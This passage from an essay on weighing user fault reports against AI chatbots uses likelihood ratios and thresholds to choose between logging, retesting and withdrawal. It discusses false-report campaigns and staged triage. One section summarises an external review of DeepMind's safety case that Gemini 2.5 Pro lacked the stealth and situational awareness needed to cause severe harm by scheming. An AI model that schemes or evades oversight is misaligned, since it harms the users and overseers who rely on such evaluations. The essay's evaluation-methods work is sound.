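If the chance of a fault is below 7%, the developer should log the reports. Between 7% and 56% it should retest, and above 56% it should withdraw the chatbot without waiting for a retest. At 21%, a retest that finds the fault raises the chance to about 83%, high enough to withdraw the chatbot, and one that doesn't lowers it to about 3%, low enough to just log the reports. This calculation leaves out harm that occurs during the retest. Including it would narrow the range in which retesting is best.

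Reports in the middle range are a signal. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* quotes a definition under which a signal need only be likely enough "to justify verificatory action".

Restricting the system is useful when the reported failure affects one part of it. The developer could stop the chatbot from answering questions about doses while the retest runs, but still let it answer questions about opening hours. If that removes nearly all the danger, it may be better than withdrawing the chatbot completely, even at 81%.

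Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the estimated harm. An evaluator could do this by defining the fault as "advice that injures a customer" and then lowering both the probability and the estimated harm because customers usually notice the mistake. It is safer to define the fault as the behaviour, such as recommending ten times the proper dose, and to count the likely injuries in the estimated harm.

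The threshold also depends on whose losses count, as it did for beekeepers and insecticide manufacturers. If customers think a missed fault is 19 times as bad as a needless withdrawal, their threshold for withdrawing the product is a 5% chance of a fault. A product that still carries that much risk after a clean evaluation is right at the threshold. The developer should set the ratio before the reports arrive, when it is harder to choose one that favours the product.

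### Objections to the procedure

#### The likelihood ratios are invented

Evaluators rarely have the data to calculate that a report is three times as likely if a fault is real as if it is not. Barrett and colleagues (2026) tried a similar exercise on a laboratory evaluation, with mixed results. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, because it lacked the necessary stealth or awareness of its own situation.

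Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the project for three months. Two of them formally assessed whether each body of evidence was more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found the process valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but "the outputs were not directly useful". They graded the evidence in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and left numbers out of their main findings because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They still think the exercise is worth trying if there is time.

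The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use. Better arithmetic would not have resolved either disagreement.

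The review also shows that laboratory evaluations, like reposted complaints, can count the same evidence more than once. DeepMind had run eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine of them checked whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. Barrett and colleagues estimated that the eleven amounted to about three distinct tests. If each test had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in DeepMind's favour, eleven independent tests would have a combined ratio of 86, while three would have a ratio of 3.4.

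One of the strongest challenges to the safety case did not require estimating likelihoods. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers although nobody had tried to hide anything. The procedure starts with the exact claim because a single documented event can contradict it.

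This one review, in which only two people did the weighing, doesn't show that numbers are useless for field reports, but it is a good reason not to publish "81%" as if somebody had measured it. Evaluators can make better use of the arithmetic by working backwards from the decision. With four independent reports and a 5% starting chance, the evaluator reaches the 20% threshold if each report is about 1.48 times as likely when the fault is real as when it isn't. The evaluator then has to judge only whether a typical report is above or below that ratio. If colleagues' answers range from 1.2 to 3, the reports have not settled the question, and a retest should be used to settle it.

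Evaluators should vary the starting chance in the same way. If it is 2% instead of 5%, each report needs a ratio of 1.87, and if it is 10%, a ratio of 1.22 is enough. Two evaluators who agree about the reports may still disagree about a withdrawal because they disagree about how good the original tests were.

#### People can organise false reports

A competitor or an angry online group could send hundreds of invented complaints, each with different wording and a different account. The procedure would count these as independent unless the evaluator accounted for the possibility of a coordinated campaign.

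The possibility of a campaign limits how much unverified reports can show, however many arrive. If a sound system has a 10% chance of attracting a campaign that looks just like these reports, the reports are at least 10% likely without a fault, and their combined ratio cannot exceed 1/0.1 = 10. If the chance of a fault starts at 5%, even 20,000 such reports could raise it to no more than about 34%. That would justify a retest in the example above, but not an immediate withdrawal. The same limit applies to honest mistakes with a shared source, such as a misleading news story.

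To get past the limit, the evaluator needs evidence that a campaign could not easily fake, such as an entry in the developer's logs or a failure that testers reproduce. Campaigners can also produce real failures by trying thousands of prompts, but those failures show only that the system can fail in those ways.

Requiring reporters to identify themselves would make campaigns harder but would also silence some honest people. As a compromise, an intermediary could confirm that a reporter works at a pharmacy without telling the developer which one. The evaluator could then count separate pharmacies without exposing an employee to a manager who would prefer that they not report.

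#### Evaluators would have to chase every complaint

The procedure would be unworkable if every complaint led to a full retest. Health departments faced this problem with cancer clusters, and the CDC's guidelines divide the response into four stages: an initial response, an assessment, a major feasibility study and an investigation of causes. Most inquiries never get past the first stage. An AI developer could begin by reading the transcript and searching the logs, and go further only if a fault still seems a serious possibility. Language models might do some of the initial sorting if experts check a sample of their work.

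The starting probability also protects evaluators from far-fetched claims. If an evaluator gives a strange fault a 0.1% chance, it would take four independent reports with a ratio of 3, or eleven with a ratio of 1.5, to reach the 7% at which a retest becomes worthwhile. Until then the reports can stay in the log, but someone has to search the log whenever a new report arrives, because otherwise evaluators will treat each report as the first.
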